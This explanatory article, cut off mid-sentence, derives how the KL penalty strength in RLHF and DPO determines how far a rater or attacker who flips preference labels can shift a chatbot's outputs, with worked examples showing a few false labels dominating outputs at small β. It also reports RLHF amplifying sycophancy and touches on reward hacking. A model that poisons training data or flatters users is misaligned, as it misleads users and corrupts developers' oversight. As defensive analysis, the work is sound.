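# How the strength of KL regularization determines what manipulating a reward model can achieve

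## Reward models, the KL penalty and what manipulation means

Companies commonly finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Suppose one rater wants the chatbot to recommend a certain brand of running shoe. Whenever only one of two answers names the brand, the rater picks that one, even if the other is more helpful. Honest raters outnumber this one, so naming the brand raises an answer's score only slightly.

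How much more often the finished chatbot recommends the shoe depends partly on the size of that rise. It also depends on the weight the developer gives to a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. The rater does not control this weight and probably never sees it. The penalty measures movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its weight, β, is called the KL coefficient.

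### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one of them. This probability distribution over responses is called a policy, and the policy before any reward optimization is the reference policy, π_ref. In a simple example, the reference policy has only two possible responses to a question about running shoes. Response A recommends the brand and has probability 0.2, and response B gives neutral advice and has probability 0.8.

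Next the developer collects comparisons between responses. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked hired raters which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. The developer then trains a reward model, r, on comparisons like these to give each response a single score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

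The link between scores and choices is an assumption about odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39; an even chance has log-odds of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers response i to response j equal the difference between their scores:

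log [ P(i preferred) / P(j preferred) ] = r(i) − r(j)

A score difference of 1 then predicts that raters choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time, and a difference of 0.1 predicts 52.5%. Training the reward model finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Lambert calls the assumption a useful approximation of human preferences, and points out that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A manipulator therefore has to raise one response's score relative to the others.

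### Training with a penalty, best-of-n and DPO

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the language model by reinforcement learning. The model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. Meanwhile the penalty charges the new policy, π, for its KL divergence from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], summed over all responses y

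With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose training raises the probability of response A from 0.2 to 0.5. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats. It rises to 1.146 nats at a probability of 0.9, and to log 5 = 1.609 nats for a model that always recommends the shoe. The order of the two distributions matters (exchanging them in the first calculation gives 0.193). In the order used here, the penalty is heaviest for putting probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. It is infinite for a response that the reference policy never gives, so no change in the scores can make a penalized policy give that response.

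Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. β works as a price, in units of reward per nat. Moving response A from 0.2 to 0.5 costs 0.022 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.223 units at β = 1. The same move raises expected reward by 0.3 times A's lead over B. It beats staying at the reference policy if that lead exceeds 0.07 in the first case, but in the second the lead has to exceed 0.74.

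Real training code cannot sum over all possible responses, so it subtracts β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the reward of each response it samples. On average, these amounts equal the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes the usual refinement, which spreads the penalty over the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) but gives the reward once, at the end. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

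Best-of-n selection uses the scores without changing the model. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The developer sets the pressure through n rather than β, and n = 1 gives back the reference policy. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] and uses this score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The β is the same coefficient as before, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference policy. A false label in DPO changes this implicit score instead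 of the output of a reward model.

### Why developers added the penalty

The KL penalty predates today's RLHF-trained chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it in *Sequence Tutor* to tune networks that composed melodies and designed molecules. Their rewards included hand-written rules of music theory. They argued that hand-made rewards often cannot be fully trusted, so the tuned network should stay close to what it had learned from data. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, where it favoured realistic replies and discouraged collapse into a few stock phrases.

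Ziegler and colleagues showed that a model can lose its fluency without the penalty. They trained a model to continue passages of fiction, and rewarded it with the score of a classifier that judged whether text was positive. The outputs were gibberish along the lines of "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated them 99.97% positive on average. Adding a bonus for variety did not make the text fluent. So the penalty has to supply a standard of normal language, which the reward lacks, as well as keep the outputs diverse.

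The other reason for the penalty is that a reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that range. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model at different values of β and asked raters to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, human approval fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback, also justifies the penalty as a guard against language that the reward model rates highly but that is poor or unnatural.

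There is evidence that the penalty does less than this suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the trained reward model with a "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. In that experiment, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from π_ref. At a given divergence, it raised the trained model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty depends only on π and π_ref, so it applies equally to a move towards better advice and an equally large move towards manipulating the reward model.

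*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the best policy, proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), as the updated belief. On this reading, β sets how much the evidence counts, and a manipulator is someone who plants evidence. Lambert says that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, but reports in *Lecture 10* that some recent recipes leave it out.

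### Reward shift, honest gap and policy gain

Back to the shoe. Suppose raters compare responses A and B 100 times, and honest labels would favour the neutral response B in 62 of them. The Bradley–Terry model then puts B ahead by log(62/38) = 0.49. This is the honest gap, Δ: the amount by which the manipulator's favoured response trails its rival before any manipulation. (Δ is negative if the favoured response already leads.)

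Now the rater reverses three labels, so B wins only 59 comparisons and its lead falls to log(59/41) = 0.36. The reward shift, δ, is the change that manipulation makes to a response's reward relative to the other responses, here 0.13. The calculation is this simple only because each response in the example has its own score that can be set independently. A real reward model generalizes, so false labels on one prompt also change scores on similar prompts, while honest labels elsewhere counteract those changes, and δ is the net effect.

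The rater cares about the chatbot's behaviour. The policy gain is the increase in the probability of the favoured response, or in the manipulator's expected utility, that the reward shift causes. At β = 1, the best policy recommends the shoe with probability 0.133 under honest labels and 0.148 under the altered labels, so the policy gain is 0.015. Both probabilities are below the initial 0.2 because B still scores higher. The right baseline is what honest training would have produced, so a manipulator can gain even when training makes the favoured response less likely than it was at the start.

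With two responses, the gain in expected utility is the gain in probability times the difference in how much the rater values them. With many responses, the same gain in probability can produce different gains in expected utility, because some of the added probability may come from answers that the rater liked almost as well.

### Where a reward shift comes from

The rater in the example is misreporting strategically. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models such a rater as having a true reward function but labelling according to a different one, chosen to steer the final policy. The rater's utility is the average true reward that the final policy earns. In the paper's language-model example, raters misreport to reinforce narratives they favour.

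Reversed labels may be hard to notice because honest people often disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so reversing 3% of the labels would not stand out. Ziegler and colleagues, who collected labels during training, also warned that by the time they identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

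Someone with access to the dataset can deliberately tamper with it, perhaps only to do damage, without any rater being involved. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat this as a separate line of research, in which an attacker controls some fraction of the samples. The attacker can only flip preferences in some of that work, but can also change the responses in other work.

A shift can also arise without anyone intending it. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to check, and the researchers suspect that some raters looked for them. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Fitting the reward model can add a further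 bias. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time.

These cases call for different remedies: better incentives, tighter security and clearer instructions. But the best policy for a given β depends only on the scores, so the same shift in scores has the same effect whatever the motive. An analysis of the penalty can therefore take the size of δ as given.

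### The convention for β

Here β always multiplies the KL term, so a small β means weak regularization. Notation differs between papers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a theoretical study of the same objective, calls the coefficient η, and some work multiplies the reward by β instead. Copying a formula without converting its notation can reverse a conclusion.

| Source | Objective as written | Value of β in the present convention |
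|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues | reward − β × KL | β |
| Jaques and colleagues, in both papers | reward / c − KL | c |
| *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* | reward − η × KL | η |
| Lambert, chapter on regularization | reward − λ × KL | λ |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | (1 − β) × reward − β × KL | β / (1 − β) |
| Work that puts β on the reward | β × reward − KL | 1 / β |

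Even after conversion, two values of β are comparable only if the reward scales match, because multiplying every score and β by ten doesn't change the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 under the reference policy, whereas Stiennon and colleagues report fixing only an average. The effect of a shift δ in the reward depends on the ratio δ/β, so a shift of 0.13 is small when β is 1 and very large when β is 0.01.

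## Derivation: how a fixed reward shift changes output probabilities

To derive the ratio δ/β, we first find the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. We then raise one output's score by δ and find the best policy again. Comparing the two policies shows what the manipulator has achieved.

### The best policy for a given set of scores

Take a single prompt. Nothing is lost by this, since the policy can use a different distribution for each prompt. The objective for a policy π is

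J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Both sums weight their terms by π(y), so they combine into one. Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − r(y)/β }

Now r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), and subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing inside it:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The sum is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the weights π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) generally don't add up to one, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns them into one:

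π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the weights by Z π*(y), and using the fact that the probabilities π(y) add up to one, leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Z depends on the reference policy, the scores and β, but not on π, so training can change only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The objective therefore reaches its maximum, β log Z, only when π equals π*.

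In the shoe example, suppose response A scores 0, response B scores its honest lead of 0.49, and β is 1. The weights are 0.2 for A and 0.8 × exp(0.49) = 1.305 for B, so Z is 1.505 and the best policy, π*, recommends the shoe with probability 0.2/1.505 = 0.133. Its objective value is log 1.505 = 0.409, compared with 0.392 for the reference policy and 0.266 for always giving response B. The shortfalls, 0.017 and 0.143, equal the KL divergences of those two policies from π*.

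*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the formula to research on control by Todorov in 2006 and by Peters and colleagues in 2010. Korbak, Perez and Buckley set it out for language models in 2022, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and a year later Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues gave the proof above in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an AI agent's whole trajectory, from the start of a task to its end, so the result is not limited to single answers.

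Korbak and colleagues distinguish the target distribution, which the reward, the reference policy and β define, from the attempt to approximate it through training. Either can go wrong independently. Tampering with the reward model changes the target, so a better training algorithm would approximate the altered target more closely and offer no protection.

### The odds multiplier

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. It cancels, however, when one response is compared with another:

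π*(i) / π*(j) = [ π_ref(i) / π_ref(j) ] × exp( [r(i) − r(j)] / β )

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain how image generators go wrong when a flawed reward ranks a worse image above a better one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why trained models lose diversity, and stresses that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by exp(10), or about 22,000. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever β is.

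Now suppose manipulation raises the favored response's score by δ and leaves all other scores alone. Call the response's probability under the honestly trained policy p. The shift multiplies its weight by exp(δ/β) and does nothing to the other weights, so the weights are now in the proportion p·exp(δ/β) to 1 − p. Dividing by their sum gives the new probability:

p′ = p·exp(δ/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(δ/β))

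The same result is simpler in terms of odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = exp(δ/β) × p / (1 − p)

A reward shift of δ multiplies the favored response's odds by exp(δ/β). All the other responses lose probability in the same proportion, so a manipulator who can raise only one score cannot control how the loss is divided among them. When δ/β is small, the favored response's probability rises by about p(1 − p)δ/β, where p is its probability under the honest policy. This gain is largest when p = 1/2.

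Using the probability under π_ref as p can give a very wrong answer. In the shoe example, the three reversed labels shift the score by 0.126 (rounded to 0.13 earlier), which multiplies the odds of recommending the shoe by 3.5 at β = 0.1. Applied to the reference probability of 0.2, that gives 0.47. But honest training at β = 0.1 cuts the probability from 0.2 to 0.0019, because response B's lead under the honest reward is also divided by β and exponentiated. The manipulation therefore raises the probability from 0.0019 to 0.0065.

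A manipulator usually cares about a kind of response rather than one exact wording. If the shift raises the reward of every response that names the brand by the same δ, the formula still holds, with p as the total probability of those responses. If the shift varies among them, the multiplier for the group's odds is the average of exp(δ(y)/β), weighted by how often the honest policy gives each response. This multiplier is larger than the one for a uniform shift with the same average, and the difference grows quickly as β falls. Suppose the shift raises the reward of half of the brand-naming responses by 0.24 and leaves the other half unchanged. At β = 1, the multiplier is 1.14, compared with 1.13 for a uniform shift of 0.12. At β = 0.05, it is 61, compared with 11 for the uniform shift.

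Shapira and colleagues derive a related formula in their study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's false belief. Their β is the inverse of the one here. They compare the trained policy with the reference policy and note that a few rare responses with extremely high scores can dominate the average for their group. Strong optimization may then favour a group that weak optimization would have suppressed. They also find that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), with p now taken under the reference policy, and infer that a model confident in its own answer hardly becomes more sycophantic. This inference is a good guide when the tilt is mild, but confidence gives much less protection when the tilt is strong. For example, multiplying the odds by 406, as happens in one of the cases below, raises a probability of 0.1% to 28.9%.

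The manipulated policy is also the policy that training would produce if the developer took the honest policy as the reference and used the shift δ as the only reward. The effects of successive rounds of training therefore accumulate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this property to analyse developers who train in rounds and reset the reference policy to the latest model each time. Training k times on the same reward with these resets leads to the same optimum as training once with β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore multiply the favored response's odds by as much as one round at β = 0.02, even though the developer would report β = 0.1. In that paper's experiments, the two procedures earned matching scores from the reward model, but resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward. The equivalence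 applies only to the optimum, and the path training takes to get there evidently matters too.

### Constants, scales and missing responses

Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change the Bradley–Terry predictions. It also doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies all the weights and Z by the same factor, exp(c/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* proves this for a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt.

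Rescaling the scores changes π*, because they enter it only through r(y)/β. Multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Suppose two developers both use β = 0.05 and both collect false labels that raise the favored response's score by 0.12. The first developer leaves the scores as the Bradley–Terry model fitted them. The second divides all scores by their standard deviation of 2, which halves the shift to 0.06. The shift multiplies the favored response's odds by 11 for the first developer and by 3.3 for the second, whose penalty is equivalent to β = 0.1 on the first developer's scale.

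A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, because the penalty for giving it any probability is infinite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the unique best policy does too, so training cannot remove a response entirely.

In practice this is weak protection against manipulation, because the usual output layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability. The size of the shift needed to promote an unlikely response protects against manipulation. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one half takes a shift of 20.7 × β. At β = 0.1 the shift is 2.07, which would require moving evenly split labels to 89% in the response's favor. At β = 0.02 it is only 0.41, which would require moving them to 60%.

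As β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference policy supports, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). When β is exactly zero, the reference policy drops out of the objective. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

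### From labels to outputs

A manipulator who misreports preferences affects the reward model's scores only through the labels. If the model fits the labels exactly, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose honest raters split evenly between the favored response and each alternative, and manipulation raises the favored response's share to 53%. The score difference then rises from zero to log(53/47), or about 0.12.

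Suppose also that the favored response starts with a probability of 5%. Since all the honest scores are equal, honest training would leave it at 5% for every β, which makes the cases easy to compare.

| β | Odds multiplier, exp(0.12/β) | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 14.9% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 36.8% |
| 0.02 | 406 | 95.5% |

The same three points of label share make almost no difference in the first row but dominate the model's output in the last. They raise the label odds from 1 to 53/47 = 1.128. Since δ is the logarithm of this odds ratio, exp(δ/β) is the ratio raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the policy's odds change by the same factor as the raters' odds. The penalty dampens the change when β is above 1, and training amplifies it when β is below 1, with the exponent reaching 50 at β = 0.02.

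Near an even split, a three-point rise in win rate increases the score difference by about 0.12. The same rise has a larger effect towards the ends, because the log-odds change faster there. Going from 90% to 93% produces a shift of 0.39, and going from 1% to 4% produces 1.42. A response that almost always loses is therefore the easiest to shift, although one that wins 1% of the time starts with a score 4.6 below its competitor's.

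Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow this chain from labels to outputs for a bias that needs no manipulator. They suggest that raters who work under sustained strain, for instance on distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state makes them more likely to prefer such a response by an amount d. The overall preference then rises by f × d. With f = 20% and d = 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. The reward model absorbs this as a score difference of about 0.12, and the best policy multiplies the response's odds by exp(0.12/β). (They write λ for β, and use δ for the change in label probability.)

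They argue that having many raters doesn't dilute a consistent push by a minority of them, because f × d is the same for a thousand labels as for a million. Independent errors centred on the honest preference, by contrast, tend to average out as labels accumulate. Raters may also share a vendor, a region and a workload, so their judgements may be correlated. Correlation leaves the average shift unchanged but makes it harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

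The same arithmetic applies to deliberate misreporting, where d can be much larger. If honest raters split evenly, a rater who always votes for the favored response chooses it 50 percentage points more often than they do. Such raters need to supply only 6% of the labels to raise that response's share of the votes to 53%.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values of f, d and the correlation to show the mechanism, and they say that the size of the effect in real systems has not yet been measured. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation, with little from ranking chatbot answers. So the paper gives no reason to expect a 3-point shift in particular. It does show that if something moves the labels by that much, and the reward model learns the shift, the policy's odds change by the factor in the table.

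### Why DPO obeys the same formula

The same relation between labels and outputs holds in DPO, because its training objective comes from solving the formula for π* for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the term β log Z cancels:

log [ P(i preferred) / P(j preferred) ] = β log [ π*(i) / π_ref(i) ] − β log [ π*(j) / π_ref(j) ]

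DPO adjusts the policy to bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the recorded choices. If it matches them exactly, dividing by β and moving the reference terms across gives

log [ π(i) / π(j) ] = log [ π_ref(i) / π_ref(j) ] + (1/β) × (log-odds of the labels)

False labels that change the preference log-odds by δ therefore change the policy's log-odds by δ/β, with or without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. If false labels raise the rate at which a response is preferred from 50% to 53%, and the policy initially produces that response with probability 5%, the probability rises to 14.9% at β = 0.1 and to 6.3% at β = 0.5.

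DPO differs in having no intermediate score for the developer to rescale, so 1/β is directly the power to which training raises the odds ratio in the labels. This makes systems easier to compare. However, the usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes a fixed amount of noise in the raters' choices. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that if the formula instead divides the score difference by a noise scale, which is larger for less consistent raters, then the β in DPO equals the KL coefficient divided by that scale. A DPO run at β = 0.1 could therefore stand for a KL coefficient of 0.1 with ordinary raters or 0.2 with raters twice as noisy. Only the ratio affects the policy, so the manipulator's effect is the same in both cases.

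### Where the formula idealizes

The derivation assumes that the reward model fits the labels exactly, which is often impossible with more than two responses. Suppose raters compare three responses, i, j and k, equally often and split evenly on every pair. Manipulation then moves the split between i and j to 53% in favour of i but leaves the other two pairs alone. No three scores can reproduce all of these results, because i would have to score 0.12 above j while k scored the same as both. The maximum-likelihood scores put i 0.04 above k and j 0.04 below it, so i leads j by only 0.08. The two unmanipulated comparisons thus reduce the shift by a third, and at β = 0.05 the multiplier for the odds of i against j falls from 11 to 5. If manipulation also moves the split between i and k to 53% in favour of i, then i leads both j and k by the full 0.12. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge similar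 limits in their own analysis, which assumes unlimited comparison data and a policy that reaches the optimum exactly, whereas real reward models learn from finite data with limited capacity.

The larger assumption is that training reaches the optimum. An algorithm that learns from sampled responses gets no signal from a response it never samples, so the one-in-a-billion response in the earlier example would probably stay that rare, whatever its score. The model may also be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. If the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, then as β shrinks, any advantage in expected reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference policy. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that training then drifts towards policies that give a single valid output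 almost every time, because these are easy for a language model to learn. If this is right, the odds formula can fail badly at small β, because one of several equally rewarded responses can end up with almost all the probability.

In DPO, a very small β can have the opposite effect to the one in the table. Kruzhilov shows that β also multiplies the size of each training update, so cutting it by a factor of ten makes the first step ten times smaller. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a public preference dataset with a fixed learning rate. Divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to a peak of 0.83 at β = 0.002, as expected from the formula, but at β = 0.0005 the model barely moved. The experiment used a basic optimizer. With the adaptive optimizers that are standard for language models, the effect is partly hidden and appears only when β is very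 small. In practice, then, the manipulator's influence in DPO can't keep growing exponentially as β shrinks, because at some point training no longer gets anywhere near the policy that the formula describes.

The derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. A language model writes one token at a time, but the optimum is the same. In token form, the best policy multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the ways the reference policy might finish the response after that token, and then rescales. The model has to learn all of these adjustments from a score that usually arrives only once the response is complete. Each adjustment can be tiny. For an unlikely response of 200 tokens, a multiplier of 11 raises each token's probability by an average of 1.2%.

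## Derivation: when a smaller penalty raises the manipulator's gain and when it lowers it

A reward shift of δ multiplies the odds of the manipulator's favored response by exp(δ/β), which grows as β falls. But β also affects the odds under honest training. If honest raters rank the favored response below the alternatives, a smaller β lowers those odds. In the shoe example, the three reversed labels add 1.5 percentage points to the brand's probability at β = 1, 2.2 points at β = 0.5 and 0.5 points at β = 0.1. We need a formula that contains both effects to see which is larger.

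### The gain with two responses

Let a be the log-odds of the favored response against its rival under the reference policy. Honest training lowers them by Δ/β, and manipulation then raises them by δ/β. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability, so the policy gain is

gain = σ(a + (δ − Δ)/β) − σ(a − Δ/β)

The gain depends strongly on the honest gap Δ when β is small but hardly at all when β is large, where it is about σ(a)(1 − σ(a))δ/β. The table gives the gain in percentage points for a shift of 0.12 when the reference policy produces both responses equally often (a = 0).

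| β | Tie (Δ = 0) | Gap smaller than the shift (Δ = 0.1) | Gap larger than the shift (Δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 41.7 | 47.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 0.0 |

In a tie, β affects only the multiplier, and as β falls the manipulator's gain approaches everything the rival had, here 50 points.

With a gap of 0.1, the favored response would have lost under honest labels, but the shift puts it ahead by 0.02. Lowering β now moves the honest probability towards zero and the manipulated one towards one, so the gain rises towards 100 points. This holds for any a, as long as Δ lies between zero and δ.

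With a gap of 0.5, the favored response still trails by 0.38 after the manipulation, so weak regularization drives its probability toward zero with or without the false labels. As β decreases, the manipulator's gain peaks at 6.1 points near β = 0.28 and then falls toward zero.

When the shift equals the gap, it creates a tie, so the favored response returns to its reference probability instead of falling to zero.

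With a gap of 0.1, honest raters choose the favored response 47.5% of the time, and the shift raises this share to 50.5%. With a gap of 0.5, the shift raises it from 37.8% to 40.6%. As β approaches zero, the policy gives all its probability to whichever response wins the majority of labels. False labels then matter only if they change the majority, which they do when the gap is 0.1 but not when it is 0.5.

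The same is true when the favored response is already well ahead. When a = 0, gaps of Δ and δ − Δ produce the same gain, so leading by 0.38 gives the same figures as trailing by 0.5. Weak regularization increases the gain from manipulation when the two responses are nearly tied and reduces it when either response is clearly ahead.

The manipulator can also gain more when the favored response was already common before training. With a gap of 0.5, the largest gain at any β is about 1 point if the reference policy gives the response 10% of the time, 6 points at 50%, and 17 points at 90%. The gain in the 90% case peaks at β = 0.15, roughly half the β at which it peaks in the 50% case. A response that starts out dominant stays common under honest training until β is quite small, and by then the multiplier is large.

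### The average over many prompts

A real model answers many prompts, and the honest gap Δ varies among them. For a fixed β, the gain as a function of Δ is the difference between two copies of the same S-shaped curve, one shifted sideways by δ. The area between the curves is δ for every β. So if the gaps are spread evenly over a range that is wide compared with β, the average gain hardly depends on β.

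Suppose the gaps are spread evenly from −2 to 2, which corresponds to honest label shares between 88% and 12%. A shift of 0.12 on every prompt produces an average gain of 2.3 percentage points at β = 1 and 3.0 at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.01. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 only concentrates the same gain on fewer prompts. At β = 0.01, the policy reverses its answer on about 3% of prompts and hardly changes on the rest.

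This is reassuring only if the false labels fall on prompts at random. A manipulator who can tell which questions divide the raters can concentrate the false labels on those questions, which raises the average. The average also rises if real gaps cluster near zero.

### A ceiling on any change

With more than two responses, manipulation can change many rewards at once, some deliberately and others because the reward model generalizes. Let s(y) be the change in the reward of response y, and let δ now be the largest s(y) minus the smallest. Then no set of responses can gain or lose more than tanh(δ/(4β)) in total probability. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows.

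To prove this, take any set of responses, for example all those that name the brand. The manipulation multiplies each response's weight by exp(s(y)/β). It therefore multiplies the odds of the set by the average of exp(s(y)/β) inside the set, divided by the average outside it, with both averages taken under the honest policy. Each average lies between the smallest and the largest multiplier, so their ratio is at most exp(δ/β). If L is the log-odds of the set under the honest policy, then

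rise in probability ≤ σ(L + δ/β) − σ(L)

The logistic curve is steepest at zero and equally steep at equal distances on either side. The right-hand side is therefore largest when L and L + δ/β lie at equal distances from zero, which means L = −δ/(2β). Substituting this value gives

σ(δ/(2β)) − σ(−δ/(2β)) = tanh(δ/(4β))

A fall in the set's probability is a rise for the remaining responses, so the same limit applies to it.

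Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove the inequality for any two probability distributions, using the Hilbert metric to measure the distance between them. Dividing each response's probability in one distribution by its probability in the other gives a set of ratios, and the distance is log(largest ratio / smallest ratio). The distance between the honest and manipulated policies is exactly δ/β. Cohen and Fausti also show that some pairs of distributions reach the bound, so no tighter bound follows from δ/β alone. *Spatial Mixing and Deterministic Approximate Counting of Multi-spin Systems* (2026) uses the same inequality in an unrelated problem.

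| δ/β | β if δ = 0.12 | Largest possible change | Honest probability at which a rise reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 points | 48.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 12.4 points | 43.8% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 24.5 points | 37.8% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 46.2 points | 26.9% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 76.2 points | 11.9% |
| 8 | 0.015 | 96.4 points | 1.8% |

In near-ties, the manipulator's gain comes close to the ceiling. At β = 0.1, for example, a gap of 0.1 produces a gain of 28.1 points out of a possible 29.1. When a = 0 and the gap is exactly half the shift, the gain reaches the ceiling at every β.

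A developer can also work backwards to choose β. To guarantee that a shift of 0.12 moves no probability by more than 5 percentage points, they need a β of at least 0.6. But the developer sees only the manipulated scores, so they have to guess the shift δ.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) derives a related bound for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The bound also holds for the KL penalty, because the reference policy contributes the same term before and after the reward shifts. For a single choice, the probability changes by at most the largest absolute change in reward divided by 2β. Only differences in reward matter, so a shift with range δ can be centred to run from −δ/2 to δ/2. This gives a bound of δ/(4β), which is close to tanh(δ/(4β)) for small shifts but exceeds 100% for large ones.

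Xu also shows that without regularization, when several responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them the unique best, and the policy jumps to it. With any positive β, the policy changes continuously, although it can change very steeply.

### Which direction behaviour moves

The ceiling limits the size of a change but leaves its direction open. Shapira and colleagues settle the direction with an exact formula. Let g(y) be any bounded numerical feature of a response, for instance 1 if it names the brand and 0 if not. Their Theorem 1, converted from their inverse β, is

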